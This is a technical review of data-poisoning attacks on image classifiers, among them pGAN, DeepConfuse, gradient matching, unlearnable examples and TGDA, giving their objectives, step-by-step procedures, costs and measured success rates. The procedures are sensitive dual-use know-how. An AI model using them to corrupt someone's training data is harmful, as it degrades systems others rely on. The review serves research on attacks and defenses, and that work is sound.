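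Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*, report the MNIST result as an "accuracy degradation" of 91.1% for the direct method and 83.4% for the generator. These figures are actually the error rates after the attack, and accuracy fell by 88 and 80 percentage points respectively.

Even those falls are weak evidence of how the attack would affect ordinary training, because the victim in this experiment updates its network on the poisoned image alone, with no clean images to offset the change in the parameters. Yang and colleagues say that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack.

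### pGAN: a generator with two opponents

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, has two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the *discriminator* estimates the probability that an image is genuine. In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) added a third network, the target classifier, and called the combination pGAN. The attacker chooses the poison's label, and the discriminator compares the generated images with genuine images of that class.

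Let $P(x)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is genuine, $\ell_C(x)$ the classifier's loss on $x$ with its assigned label, and $\lambda$ the share of poison in the classifier's training data. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over genuine images $x$ or random inputs $z$. The two scores in the game are

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x[\log P(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-P(G(z)))],$$

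$$W = -\big((1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ell_C(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z[\ell_C(G(z))]\big),$$

and the whole problem is

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{P,\,C}\;\; \alpha\, S + (1-\alpha)\, W.$$

Training the discriminator raises $S$ by separating genuine images from generated ones. Training the classifier raises $W$ by fitting the mixture of clean and poisoned data, as any victim would. Training the generator lowers the weighted sum, which pushes the generator towards images that pass for genuine and that the classifier gets wrong.

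The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances these two aims. Suppose a realistic image has $P = 0.8$ and a classifier loss of 0.2, while an odd-looking one has $P = 0.2$ and a loss of 2. In the generator's update, each image contributes $\alpha\log(1-P) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell_C$, and lower is better. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the realistic image contributes −1.47 and the odd one −0.40, so the generator moves towards realistic images. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the contributions are −0.34 and −1.82, so it moves towards odd-looking images with a high classifier loss. The two images contribute equally at about $\alpha = 0.56$.

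Apart from a constant factor, $-W$ is the shared loss of the min-max attack in the previous section. pGAN therefore has the same advantage and the same bias. Its generator needs no gradient through the classifier's training, but it favours poison that the classifier cannot fit. But the argument for swapping the order of the two optimisations fails here, because a network's loss is not convex.

In each round, Muñoz-González and colleagues updated the discriminator and the classifier four times each and the generator once. They trained pGAN for 2,000 epochs on MNIST, the same number they used for the final victim model. They report no running times, but by a rough count this takes about as much computation as ten ordinary training runs on the same data.

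### What pGAN achieved

The main test used pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The victim was a network with two hidden layers, trained on 500 images per class. Before training, a filter discarded images far from their neighbours in a trusted set, with a threshold that removed about 5% of the genuine images. The poisoned images were labelled "5" or "ankle boot" and replaced genuine images of that class. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained five generators for each value of $\alpha$ and tested each one ten times.

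With $\alpha = 0.1$, the most damaging value tested, the error on MNIST rose from 2.5% without poison to just over 12% when 40% of the training set was poison. On Fashion-MNIST the error started at 4.75% and rose less. Larger values of $\alpha$ did less damage on both datasets.

These are very large amounts of poison. At 40%, the attacker has replaced 400 of the 500 genuine 5s, and the poisoning fraction, the ratio of poisoned to clean images, is 67% (400 to 600). Some of the extra error may come from having only 100 genuine 5s left to learn from. In another test, the attacker replaced 20% of the data in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 images, and the gap between the poisoned and clean classifiers shrank as the training set grew. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make learning more stable and limit indiscriminate attacks.

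For $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator produced few of the unusual images at the edge of the class. But the realism constraint weakened the attack in a two-dimensional test with 40 genuine points and 8 poisoned ones. Poison made without the constraint ($\alpha = 0$) moved the boundary of a logistic regression a long way, while poison made with any level of it hardly moved the boundary.

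The share of poison used while training pGAN, $\lambda$, also matters. If $\lambda$ is small, the discriminator's gradients overwhelm the classifier's, and the generator learns to produce realistic points that do less damage. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend a large $\lambda$ even if the attacker will insert only a little poison. In the MNIST experiments, $\lambda$ was about 42%. An attacker who follows this advice computes the poison against a classifier far more contaminated than the real victim.

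They applied this setting to a classifier of all ten digits with 10,000 training images, trying to make it classify 3s as 5s. With 4% poison, this error rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. As in the back-gradient experiments of 2017, confusing two digits took much less poison than degrading the whole classifier.

Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare pGAN directly with optimised poison because they considered the back-gradient attack too computationally demanding at this scale. Their baseline was a rule that flips the labels of images close to the other class, which the filter is less likely to detect. pGAN raised the error more than this rule did. The researchers expected plain label flips to do more damage than pGAN against a victim without a filter.

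### DeepConfuse: learning from the victim's training run

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a generator to alter existing images instead of producing new ones. Their attack, DeepConfuse, uses an autoencoder that takes a training image and outputs noise to add to it. The final layer limits the change to each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$ (here the size of the change, not the poisoning fraction), and the labels stay correct, so the attack is clean-label. They had in mind a data owner who can alter every image before release to make "unlearnable examples".

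The simplest training scheme alternates between the two networks. One step trains the classifier on the altered images, and the next adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss on clean images. Feng and colleagues found that neither network converged this way. They do not analyse the cause, but an obvious flaw is that the classifier trains on noise that changes at every step, whereas a real victim trains on a fixed dataset. The classifier's parameters therefore reflect a mixture of outdated generators, and the current generator is trained against a classifier that no real victim would have.

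They separated the two updates as follows:

1. Freeze the generator, and start a new classifier from random parameters.
2. Train the classifier on the altered images, recording its parameters and the batch of images at every step.
3. Go back to the first recorded state. Take one trial step of training from it, using the generator's current noise.
4. Measure the loss on the clean images after this trial step, and adjust the generator to raise it.
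5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other recorded state, then return to step 1 with the improved generator.

Recording the whole run takes a lot of memory, so a second version keeps two copies of the generator. The frozen copy supplies the classifier's training data while the other learns during the same run. At the end of the run, the updated copy replaces the frozen one. Reinforcement learning has a similar technique, in which a program trains on targets from a copy of its network that changes only occasionally.

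The gradient in step 4 accounts for only one training step. It treats the recorded parameters as constants and leaves out all training after the trial step. In the one-parameter example, the exact contributions to the outer gradient over a three-step run are 0.006, 0.027 and 0.080, for a total of 0.113. One-step gradients give 0.060, 0.079 and 0.080, for a total of 0.219. The sign is right, but the first step's contribution is ten times too large, because later training would have erased most of its effect. DeepConfuse may therefore favour noise that misdirects the early part of training, though the repeated complete runs also expose the generator to late stages.

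The table gives the accuracy on clean test images, averaged over ten repetitions, after Feng and colleagues altered the entire training set. The ImageNet task is to distinguish photographs of bulbuls (a kind of bird) from photographs of jellyfish.

| Dataset | Largest change to a pixel (range 0 to 1) | Clean training set | Altered training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
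| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.3% | 28.8% |

An accuracy of 0.25% on ten digits is far below the 10% expected from guessing, so the classifier has learned something systematically wrong. When Feng and colleagues gave it only the noise generated for MNIST test images, without the images themselves, it predicted the correct digit 95% of the time. It had learned to classify digits from the noise, which clean images lack. The result also shows that the generator works on images outside its training set, which an attacker needs in order to poison new data with a forward pass.

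The noise also harmed other kinds of model, including random forests and support vector machines. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) retested DeepConfuse on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a larger network than the one Feng and colleagues used to train the generator. The ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 31.1%.

DeepConfuse depends on altering most of the training set. In the reviews of *Learning to Confuse* that NeurIPS published in 2019, one reviewer pointed out that the MNIST classifier stayed accurate when the attacker altered less than 60% of the images. With 60% altered, the victim still has 24,000 clean digits, enough to train a good classifier. An outsider who can only add a few per cent of poison to a clean dataset therefore gains little from this attack.

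The generator also takes a long time to train. Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure for 500 training runs, and Fowl and colleagues put the time at five to seven days on a graphics card for simple datasets. Spread over the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this is about 9 to 12 seconds per image. Yang and colleagues' direct method took between 260 and 3,448 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so it could produce only 125 to 2,300 images in the time needed to train DeepConfuse. This comparison is rough because the hardware, victims and aims differ, but it shows why a generator appealed to someone who wanted to alter 50,000 images. However, *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports times of under three hours for two later whole-dataset attacks on CIFAR-10.

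### What generators leave unsolved

The original papers support only part of what a 2025 survey by Zhao and colleagues says about generative attacks. Zhao and colleagues write that these attacks produce highly realistic poison that is harder to detect, require much less computation and are more effective. They also describe the aim as a generator with an "unlimited supply of poisoned samples".

Only pGAN creates new images under an explicit realism constraint. Yang and colleagues' method has no such constraint, and in their MNIST test every poisoned image had a higher loss than any normal one, so a simple loss check would separate them. DeepConfuse adds noise to real images, the kind of method the survey contrasts with generative attacks.

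pGAN can indeed turn out any number of images, but they may lack variety. GANs are prone to *mode collapse*, in which the generator gives nearly the same output for every random input. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge this risk and used standard remedies, such as randomly switching off neurons during training. Repetition need not weaken an attack on a linear classifier, as the two-point theorem of Koh and colleagues shows, but that theorem does not cover neural networks.

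None of the three papers shows a generator doing clearly more damage than direct optimisation. Yang and colleagues' generator did less damage on MNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues did not compare DeepConfuse with any other optimised attack. In 2021, Fowl and colleagues compared it with noise optimised directly for each image against a fixed network. That noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 31.1% for DeepConfuse.

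The survey's formula for generative attacks also wrongly passes the validation images through the generator before measuring the loss. That would describe an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the victim's inputs after training. In the original attacks, the generator alters only training data, and the attacker wants a high loss on clean images.

The main difficulty is determining how a fully trained network responds to the poison, and a better generator would not by itself remove it. All three attacks replace that response with something easier to compute, so their weak results at small poisoning fractions do not rule out strong poison. Lu and colleagues later trained an attacker network with *total gradients*, which include how the victim's parameters change in response to the poison.

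## 2017 to 2021: why attacks on single predictions scaled first

An attacker who wants a network to misclassify one chosen photograph also has to work out how the trained network will respond to the poison. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers found shortcuts that avoid most of this calculation for a single photograph. The last of them worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. By then, indiscriminate attacks that poisoned a small share of the data had seriously damaged only small models.

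### Feature collision

Most layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the last layer separates the classes with straight boundaries in the space of those features. A developer with few images often downloads a trained network and trains only the last layer.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues exploited this habit in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). Suppose the attacker wants the model to label one particular photograph of a fish, $z$, as "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, $x$, and changes its pixels slightly until its features nearly match those of the fish. As Cinà and colleagues write it, the attacker solves

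$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the frozen layers and $\delta$ is a change too small for a person to notice. The altered picture still shows a dog, so an inspector would accept its label. In training, the last layer learns to put this picture on the "dog" side of the boundary, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

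Because $\phi$ never changes, the attacker needs no retraining and no second derivatives. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one such attack in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, and it took about a minute. The victim trained the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker altered 1% of them. The attack succeeded on 28.4% of the targets that the clean model had trouble learning and on 1.2% of those it learned easily. A later variant, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target's features with those of several poisoned images. It succeeded on 94.7% of the hard targets and 49.8% of the easy ones.

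If the victim trains every layer, $\phi$ changes during training and the two images' features move apart. *Witches' Brew* reports that the feature-collision objective succeeded in only 1.25% of attacks on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

### MetaPoison and gradient matching

*MetaPoison* (2020) was the first attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Like back-gradient optimisation, it differentiates through training steps, but only two of them. Poison computed this way could easily work at only one stage of training, so the attacker averages the result over 24 networks that have trained for different lengths of time. *Witches' Brew* estimates the computation required at about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, or 89 runs of 100 epochs each.

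*Gradient matching*, the method that *Witches' Brew* introduced, doesn't look ahead at all. If the attacker could simply insert the target with a false label, ordinary training would lower the loss on that false label. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter other images so that they pull the parameters in the same direction. Let $t$ be the gradient of the loss on the falsely labelled target, and let $p$ be the summed gradient of the poisoned images with their own labels. The attacker minimises

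$$1 - \frac{t\cdot p}{\lVert t\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Pick training images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, and add small random changes to them.
3. Compute the mismatch between $t$ and $p$, and differentiate it with respect to the pixels.
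4. Move all the poisoned images a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and undo any change beyond the permitted size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 250 times. Do all of this from eight random starting points and keep the best result.

Step 3 still needs a second derivative, because $p$ is itself a gradient. This is the same kind of product with $M$ as in the implicit gradient, but it doesn't need the inverse Hessian and involves only the poisoned images. When these make up 1% of the data, 250 steps process as many images as 2.5 epochs, and eight starts process as many as 20 epochs. For ImageNet, the attacker can download a trained network. *Witches' Brew* reports that the attack then took less than four hours of graphics-card time, and estimates that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

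| Attack on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch | Dataset | Share of images altered | Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 | 42.5% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

Matching gradients at one set of parameters may not be enough, because the victim's training passes through thousands of others. *Witches' Brew* proves that the attack reaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough. The evidence that they stay aligned is empirical, not part of the proof. In a poisoned training run, the gradients of the training batches stayed aligned with $t$ on average throughout, while in a clean run the alignment became negative after the early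 epochs.

### How much the success rates overstate

Both rates for gradient matching are averages over randomly chosen targets. Xu and colleagues ran the attack on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to make the model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, and 17% succeeded in fewer than four trials out of ten.

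To find out which targets resist, Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly over all the epochs. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes that the networks got right most often, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 they got right least often. Some successes in the second group may not be due to the poison, because a clean network sometimes already gives the wrong answer that the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed such cases from a later comparison but don't mention doing so here. For dogs, the gap was only 96% against 99% with the same amount of poison, although it widened with less. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, their measure did not reliably predict which targets would resist.

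Adding more poison raised the success rate only modestly. For ten resistant targets, altering 5% of the images instead of 1% raised it from 64% to 73%. For ten easy targets, altering only 0.1% of the images achieved a 70% success rate.

Cinà and colleagues object that researchers optimise targeted attacks on the same image they later use to score them. An attacker who wants a camera to misread a real stop sign can't know in advance exactly what image it will capture, and the attack may fail in different light. Targeted attacks also usually replace clean images with altered copies, which Xu and colleagues call notably easier than adding poison to an intact dataset.

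Even so, a 47% success rate on difficult planes is a much stronger result against a deep network than any indiscriminate attack had achieved with 1% of the data. Average success rates matter for this comparison because an indiscriminate attacker can't choose easy targets. To make a classifier useless, the attacker must overturn many of the predictions that are hard to change even when an attack targets only one of them.

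### Which difficulties belong to indiscriminate attacks

Targeted and indiscriminate attacks both fit the bilevel formula from the first section, with the same inner problem and the same Hessian, so an exact outer gradient takes about as much computation for one target as for a whole validation set. Nested training and second derivatives therefore don't explain why targeted attacks scaled first. Targeted attackers did better because they found ways to skip the exact calculation. The remaining question is why those shortcuts don't work for indiscriminate attacks.

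Attacks on single predictions scaled first partly because lowering overall accuracy requires much broader damage. A collision with one image's features changes that image's prediction, and perhaps those of a few very similar images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so lowering accuracy by ten percentage points means changing 1,000 correct predictions. At 50 altered images per target, the smallest number that Xu and colleagues tried, separate attacks on 1,000 targets would require altering all 50,000 training images. The attacker would need poison that changes many predictions at once. In the digit experiments in the previous sections, confusing one digit with another took less poison than degrading the whole classifier, which supports this explanation. But those classifiers were small, and for large networks the explanation rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

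The clean data also resist an indiscriminate attack far more directly. Let $g$ be the average gradient of the clean training data, let $p$ now be the average gradient of the poison, and let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoning fraction. The victim's training follows $g + \varepsilon p$. For a training step to lower the attacker's loss, whose gradient is $t$, this sum must point the same way as $t$:

$$t\cdot(g + \varepsilon p) > 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t\cdot p > -\frac{t\cdot g}{\varepsilon}.$$

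An indiscriminate attacker wants a high loss on data like the victim's own, so $t$ is close to $-g$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the poison must then push against $g$, the clean gradient, with 100 times the strength of $g$. The gradient of a single mislabelled photograph, by contrast, is usually nearly at a right angle to $g$. If the cosine were −0.05 (an invented figure), the poison would need only five times the strength of $g$ in the direction of $t$. Because $g$ is close to zero at the end of ordinary training, an indiscriminate attack can start to move the model, but $g$ grows as the model gets worse.

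Researchers usually describe this as a conflict between the inner and outer problems. Cinà and colleagues say the conflict makes the bilevel problem hard to solve, and Yu and Sakuma (2025) hypothesize in *Beyond Full Poisoning* that it explains why attacks fail when some of the data stay clean. Experiments described below provide good evidence that clean data limit the damage, but they do not show that the conflict makes the best poison hard to compute. The toy average in the first section has the same conflict and is easy to solve.

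Gradient matching aimed at reversing a whole task's gradient has had one direct test. Fowl and colleagues included it in a comparison on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker altered every image by up to 8/255. Accuracy fell only to 53.67%. Clean data can't explain the weak result, because every image was poisoned. The limit on the changes can't explain it either, since another attack with the same limit brought accuracy down to 6%. So gradient matching must have missed much more effective poison. A likely cause is that the gradient of the whole task changes more during training than the gradient of one fixed image, but the comparison does not test this.

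Another proposed reason is that indiscriminate attacks need more poisoning points as the dataset grows, while targeted attacks apparently don't need proportionally more. The targeted attack on CIFAR-10 altered 500 images, and the one on ImageNet altered about 640, although ImageNet is some 25 times larger. This comparison is rough because the image sizes and permitted changes also differed. Experiments on small models support the claim about indiscriminate attacks. As the training set grew, attacks on support vector machines needed to flip a larger share of the labels, and poison from pGAN did less damage when its share of the data stayed constant.

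The need to coordinate the points is a weaker explanation. Gradient matching also coordinates hundreds of images, since only their summed gradient has to match the target's, and it moves them all in the same step. Mehra and Hamm did the same in an indiscriminate attack on logistic regression. An indiscriminate attack on a deep network may need more complex coordination, with different points damaging different classes, but no experiment here measures how much computation that would add.

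### Altering every image slightly

An attacker who can alter the whole training set does not have to outweigh a majority of clean examples. Around 2021, several groups attacked this way, using changes small enough that people could still use the images. DeepConfuse had already done this with a generator, but the newer methods needed much less computation.

Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced *error-minimising noise* in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), which, unlike most poison, lowers the training loss. The attacker alternates between training a surrogate model and changing the images to reduce that model's loss on them. Yu and Sakuma explain the reasoning: a model stops learning once its loss is close to zero. In the comparison by Fowl and colleagues, a network trained on such images classified 19.85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.56% after clean training.

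Fowl and colleagues changed the images in the opposite direction, to raise the loss of a network that never changes. Their *adversarial poisons* solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_i \ell\big((x_i+\delta_i,\; y_i),\, w_c\big),$$

where $w_c$ are the parameters of a network trained on clean data and no pixel may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. There is no inner problem left. The sum also splits into a separate problem for each image, so the attacker doesn't have to coordinate the points and can treat new images as they arrive. The method takes 250 gradient steps per image, which for the whole dataset is about as much work as 250 epochs of ordinary training.

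Fowl and colleagues explain why the attacker can use one fixed network instead of predicting how the victim's network will change. To make the fixed network classify a dog as a cat, the attacker adds noise containing faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. The image keeps the label "dog", so the victim's network learns to associate these patterns with "dog". It then labels real cats "dog" because they have the same patterns. The attack only requires the two networks to use similar patterns, and poison made with a ResNet-18 also worked against four other types of network.

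Their experiments support this explanation well:

- Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so altering the images is not enough in itself.
- The victim's network fitted the altered training images almost perfectly but was right on only 6% of the clean originals.
- It confused the same pairs of classes as the attacker had used to make the noise.
- When they replaced each label with the fixed network's wrong answer, a new network trained on the same images reached 75.69% instead of 6.25%.

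On ImageNet, the basic attack reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%. It tended to push images towards a few classes, which made the added patterns less useful for predicting the label, so the victim's network may have ignored them. A second version assigned each class its own wrong class, for example by making every hen resemble an ostrich. This reduced accuracy to 1.45%, or to 3.57% with changes half as large.

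Some methods for altering whole datasets don't use a trained network. Yu and Sakuma tested one in which the attacker adds noise patterns that a linear classifier can tell apart by class. The network can then learn to classify images by the noise and ignore the picture. With changes of up to 25/255, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 19.1%. Computation is therefore hardly an obstacle when an attacker controls all the data.

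### When some of the images stay clean

These attacks lose nearly all their effect once the victim has some clean images. The table shows the test accuracy, in per cent, that Yu and Sakuma measured on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 25/255. Accuracy without poison was about 94%.

| Share of training images altered | Error-minimising noise | Adversarial poisons | Parameter matching |
|---|---|---|---|
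| 100% | 19.2 | 8.2 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 90.9 | 87.2 | 60.2 |
| 60% | 90.1 | 90.6 | 64.1 |
| 40% | 91.9 | 91.9 | 72.0 |
| 20% | – | – | 88.4 |

When a fifth of the training images are left clean, test accuracy under error-minimising noise rises from 19% to 91%. The network can probably learn to classify poisoned images by their noise and clean images by their content, and only the latter matters on clean test images.

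Fowl and colleagues compared training on such mixtures with training on the clean part alone, which is a fairer test of whether the poison does harm. A network trained on a clean 10% of CIFAR-10 reached 82.30% accuracy, and adding the other 90% in poisoned form raised this to 85.34%. When 80% of the images were clean, adding the poisoned 20% lowered accuracy from 93.90% to 93.65%. The poisoned images were of little use for training, but they did almost no harm to what the network learned from the clean ones.

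The last column of the table is Yu and Sakuma's own attack, which takes the clean images into account. The attacker trains one network on clean images mixed with randomly mislabelled ones, so that it performs badly. A second network trains on clean images mixed with the poison, and after each training step the attacker adjusts the poison to bring the second network's parameters closer to the first's. The attacker therefore minimizes the distance between the two sets of parameters instead of optimizing the conflicting objectives. The attacker doesn't know the victim's clean images, so it uses others from the same source.

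Altering 40% of the images cut accuracy to 72%, a much larger drop than losing 40% of the data would cause. This shows that the older methods had missed harmful poison, which fits the hypothesis about conflicting objectives. But unlike most of its rivals, the attack also uses clean images while computing the poison, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason they missed it. The attack needs large changes to the images, since with a limit of 8/255, accuracy stayed at 90.9% even when 80% of the images were altered. It also used a lot of poison to reach 72%, two altered images for every three clean ones.

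### Who could control that much data

Cinà and colleagues criticise attacks that assume the attacker controls almost the entire training set, which few attackers would in practice. They add that it is not very surprising if poisoning works when the attacker controls a large fraction of the data.

The usual reply is that this person may own the data, and Fowl and colleagues cite a social media company protecting its users' photographs. The owner doesn't need to control the victim's whole dataset to protect particular people. In a face-recognition test, the researchers altered only the photographs of the people to be protected. The model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%, while error-minimising noise reduced it to 16%. This fits the results on mixtures, since the model had no clean photographs of the protected people to learn from.

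The protection is incomplete, because *adversarial training*, in which the victim keeps altering the training images to raise the loss and trains on the results, restored accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-10 to 83.01%. This defense takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data, so the owner may still deter some users. Yu and Sakuma argue that a poisoned share of 40% is enough for an owner, because a victim who wanted to dilute the poison further would have to collect more clean data than the original dataset contains. Their argument is reasonable for a victim who wants one particular dataset, but less convincing for a company that scrapes thousands of sites, none of which supplies close to 40% of its data.

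The reply gives whole-dataset attacks a legitimate use, but it doesn't help an outsider who can add only a few per cent of the training data. For that attacker, Cinà and colleagues concluded that finding scalable, effective and practical indiscriminate attacks on deep networks remained an open problem, and that it was unclear whether such attacks could significantly subvert these networks in practice. They suggested borrowing faster solvers from hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, where researchers had already handled millions of outer variables.

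## 2022: the cost measured on complete datasets

By 2022 it was hard to tell which indiscriminate attack was strongest, because researchers had tested them on different models, under different assumptions about the attacker, and often with very little data. Lu and colleagues set out to compare the attacks under the same conditions. They pointed out that the 2012 attack on support vector machines used 100 training images and the 2017 back-gradient attack used 1,000, although MNIST has 60,000. Researchers had run the min-max attacks, in which attacker and victim share one loss, on larger datasets, but only against linear models.

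Testing on a small sample also understates how long an attack takes on a full dataset. At 3% poison, an attacker who places points one at a time must place 30 points for 1,000 training images and 1,800 for 60,000.

### Larger training sets are harder to poison

Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 attack and the back-gradient attack on the MNIST digits 1 and 7, varying the size of the training set but keeping the poison at 3%. Both attacks did less damage as the training set grew.

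A hundred images, as in the 2012 experiments, only loosely constrain the boundary of a classifier with many parameters. Thousands constrain it more tightly, so the same share of poison can move it much less. Dilution can't explain the difference, since the share of poison stayed the same. In the toy average from the first section, the shift depends only on the poisoning fraction, so 3% poison moves the average of a hundred numbers as far as the average of a million.

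The attacker's search may also get worse, because with 13,000 clean images the attacker has to place 390 points instead of three, and a search that moves one point at a time may coordinate them badly. More computing power could improve the search, but it would not reduce the influence of the clean data. The test doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

For their main comparison, Lu and colleagues used all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3% poison. The attacker knew the training data, the model and the training procedure. The researchers set aside 30% of the training images as the attacker's validation set, which left 42,000 MNIST images and 35,000 CIFAR-10 images for training.

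### Total gradient descent ascent

Their own attack is called *total gradient descent ascent*, or TGDA. The victim's model descends its training loss while the attacker climbs the validation loss, and the two take turns. The attacker is the leader in the Stackelberg game described in the first section, so each of the attacker's moves has to anticipate how the victim will respond. The *total* gradient includes that response. In the notation of the earlier sections it is

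$$\frac{dV}{dx} = \nabla_x V - M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_w V.$$

The first term, the poison's direct effect on the validation loss, is zero, which leaves the implicit gradient from the attacks on convex models. Those attacks trained the model fully before applying the formula, whereas TGDA applies it to a model that is still adapting to the latest poison. As Lu and colleagues set it out, the procedure is as follows:

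1. Train the victim's model on the clean data, and train an attacker network to reproduce the images it receives.
2. Pass a fixed set of training images through the attacker network. Its outputs are the poisoning points.
3. Solve $Hv = \nabla_w V$ by conjugate gradients at the model's current parameters.
4. Pass the resulting slopes, $-M^\top v$, back through the attacker network, and adjust that network to raise the validation loss.
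5. Train the victim's model for 20 steps on the clean data and the new poison, continuing from its current parameters.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 200 epochs.

To measure the damage, they then train a new model from scratch on the clean data and the final poison.

The one-parameter example shows why step 5 matters. The clean model has $w = 1$, where the validation loss is at its minimum, so the formula gives an outer gradient of zero for a poisoning point at $x_c = 1$, and the attacker would never move the point. After one training step of size 0.1 on the poisoned data, $w$ is 0.8 and the formula gives 0.087. After three steps it gives 0.124, close to the exact value of 0.130.

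The MNIST experiments show the same pattern. When Lu and colleagues left out the victim's training steps, the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points for logistic regression and 0.02 for a small neural network. With one training step per attacker update, accuracy fell by 2.38 and 1.01 points, and with 20 steps it fell by 2.79 and 1.50.

Twenty steps do not bring the slopes of a neural network's training loss to zero, so the gradient in step 4 is still an approximation. The conjugate gradient method also relies on the loss curving upwards in every direction, and a network's loss may not.

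### Why more poison takes hardly any more time

Like the autoencoder in DeepConfuse, the attacker network turns real images into altered ones. It also takes each image's label as input but leaves it unchanged, so Lu and colleagues classify the attack as clean-label. They set no limit on the size of the changes, but the poison stays close to real images because the network starts out copying its input. The poison used against the neural networks looked much like ordinary digits, while the poison used against logistic regression was visibly altered.

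Unlike the earlier generators, TGDA estimates the victim's full response, and it uses one estimate for all the poisoning points. The linear system in step 3 has one unknown per model parameter, regardless of the number of points. Once the attacker has $v$, they can compute the slopes for all the points with ordinary backward passes. Doubling the number of poisoning points therefore requires no extra training runs or linear systems.

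Lu and colleagues conclude that the running time does not grow with the poisoning fraction. More images do have to pass through both networks, but going from 3% to 100% poison only about doubles the training set. For the same increase, the back-gradient attack would have to optimise 33 times as many points, each one separately.

An attacker could get the same saving without an attacker network by updating all the images jointly, as Mehra and Hamm did.

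Timings reported by Lu and colleagues imply that one attacker update still takes about as long as 20 training steps. Running 20 attacker updates for every training step took ten times as long as running one attacker update for every 20 training steps.

### Results on MNIST

The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points and the running time of each attack in hours. Without poison, accuracy was 92.35% for logistic regression, 98.04% for a three-layer network and 99.13% for a convolutional network. The label flips follow a fixed rule and need no optimisation.

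| Attack, 3% poison | Logistic regression: loss | Hours | Three-layer network: loss | Hours | Convolutional network: loss | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | 0.7 | −0.03 | 13 | −0.42 | 63 |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 | 19 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 27 | 0.37 | 239 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| TGDA | 2.79 | 1.1 | 1.50 | 15 | 1.11 | 75 |

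The back-gradient attack ran for about 90 days against the convolutional network and added roughly ten errors on the 10,000 test images. TGDA took three days and added 111. The printed accuracies give drops of 0.11 percentage points for back-gradient and 0.08 for improved min-max, slightly more than the printed losses.

The attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 1.11 points but more than doubled its errors, because the clean network was wrong on just 0.87% of the test images. Logistic regression's errors rose by about a third. Lu and colleagues describe the convolutional network as the most robust of the three models, which is true of the points lost but not of the relative increase in errors.

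Optimisation gains little against logistic regression. Label flips, which take no computing time, do more than half as much damage as the best attacks. Flips are nearly harmless against the neural networks. Even when the researchers added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, accuracy fell by only 0.10 and 0.07 points.

The basic min-max attack made both neural networks slightly more accurate. It searches for poison on which the model has a high loss, but a flexible network can learn such examples without getting worse on clean data. Those examples may even have served as useful extra training data. The improved version also uses target parameters, which Lu and colleagues say are hard to find for neural networks because flipping labels barely changes these models.

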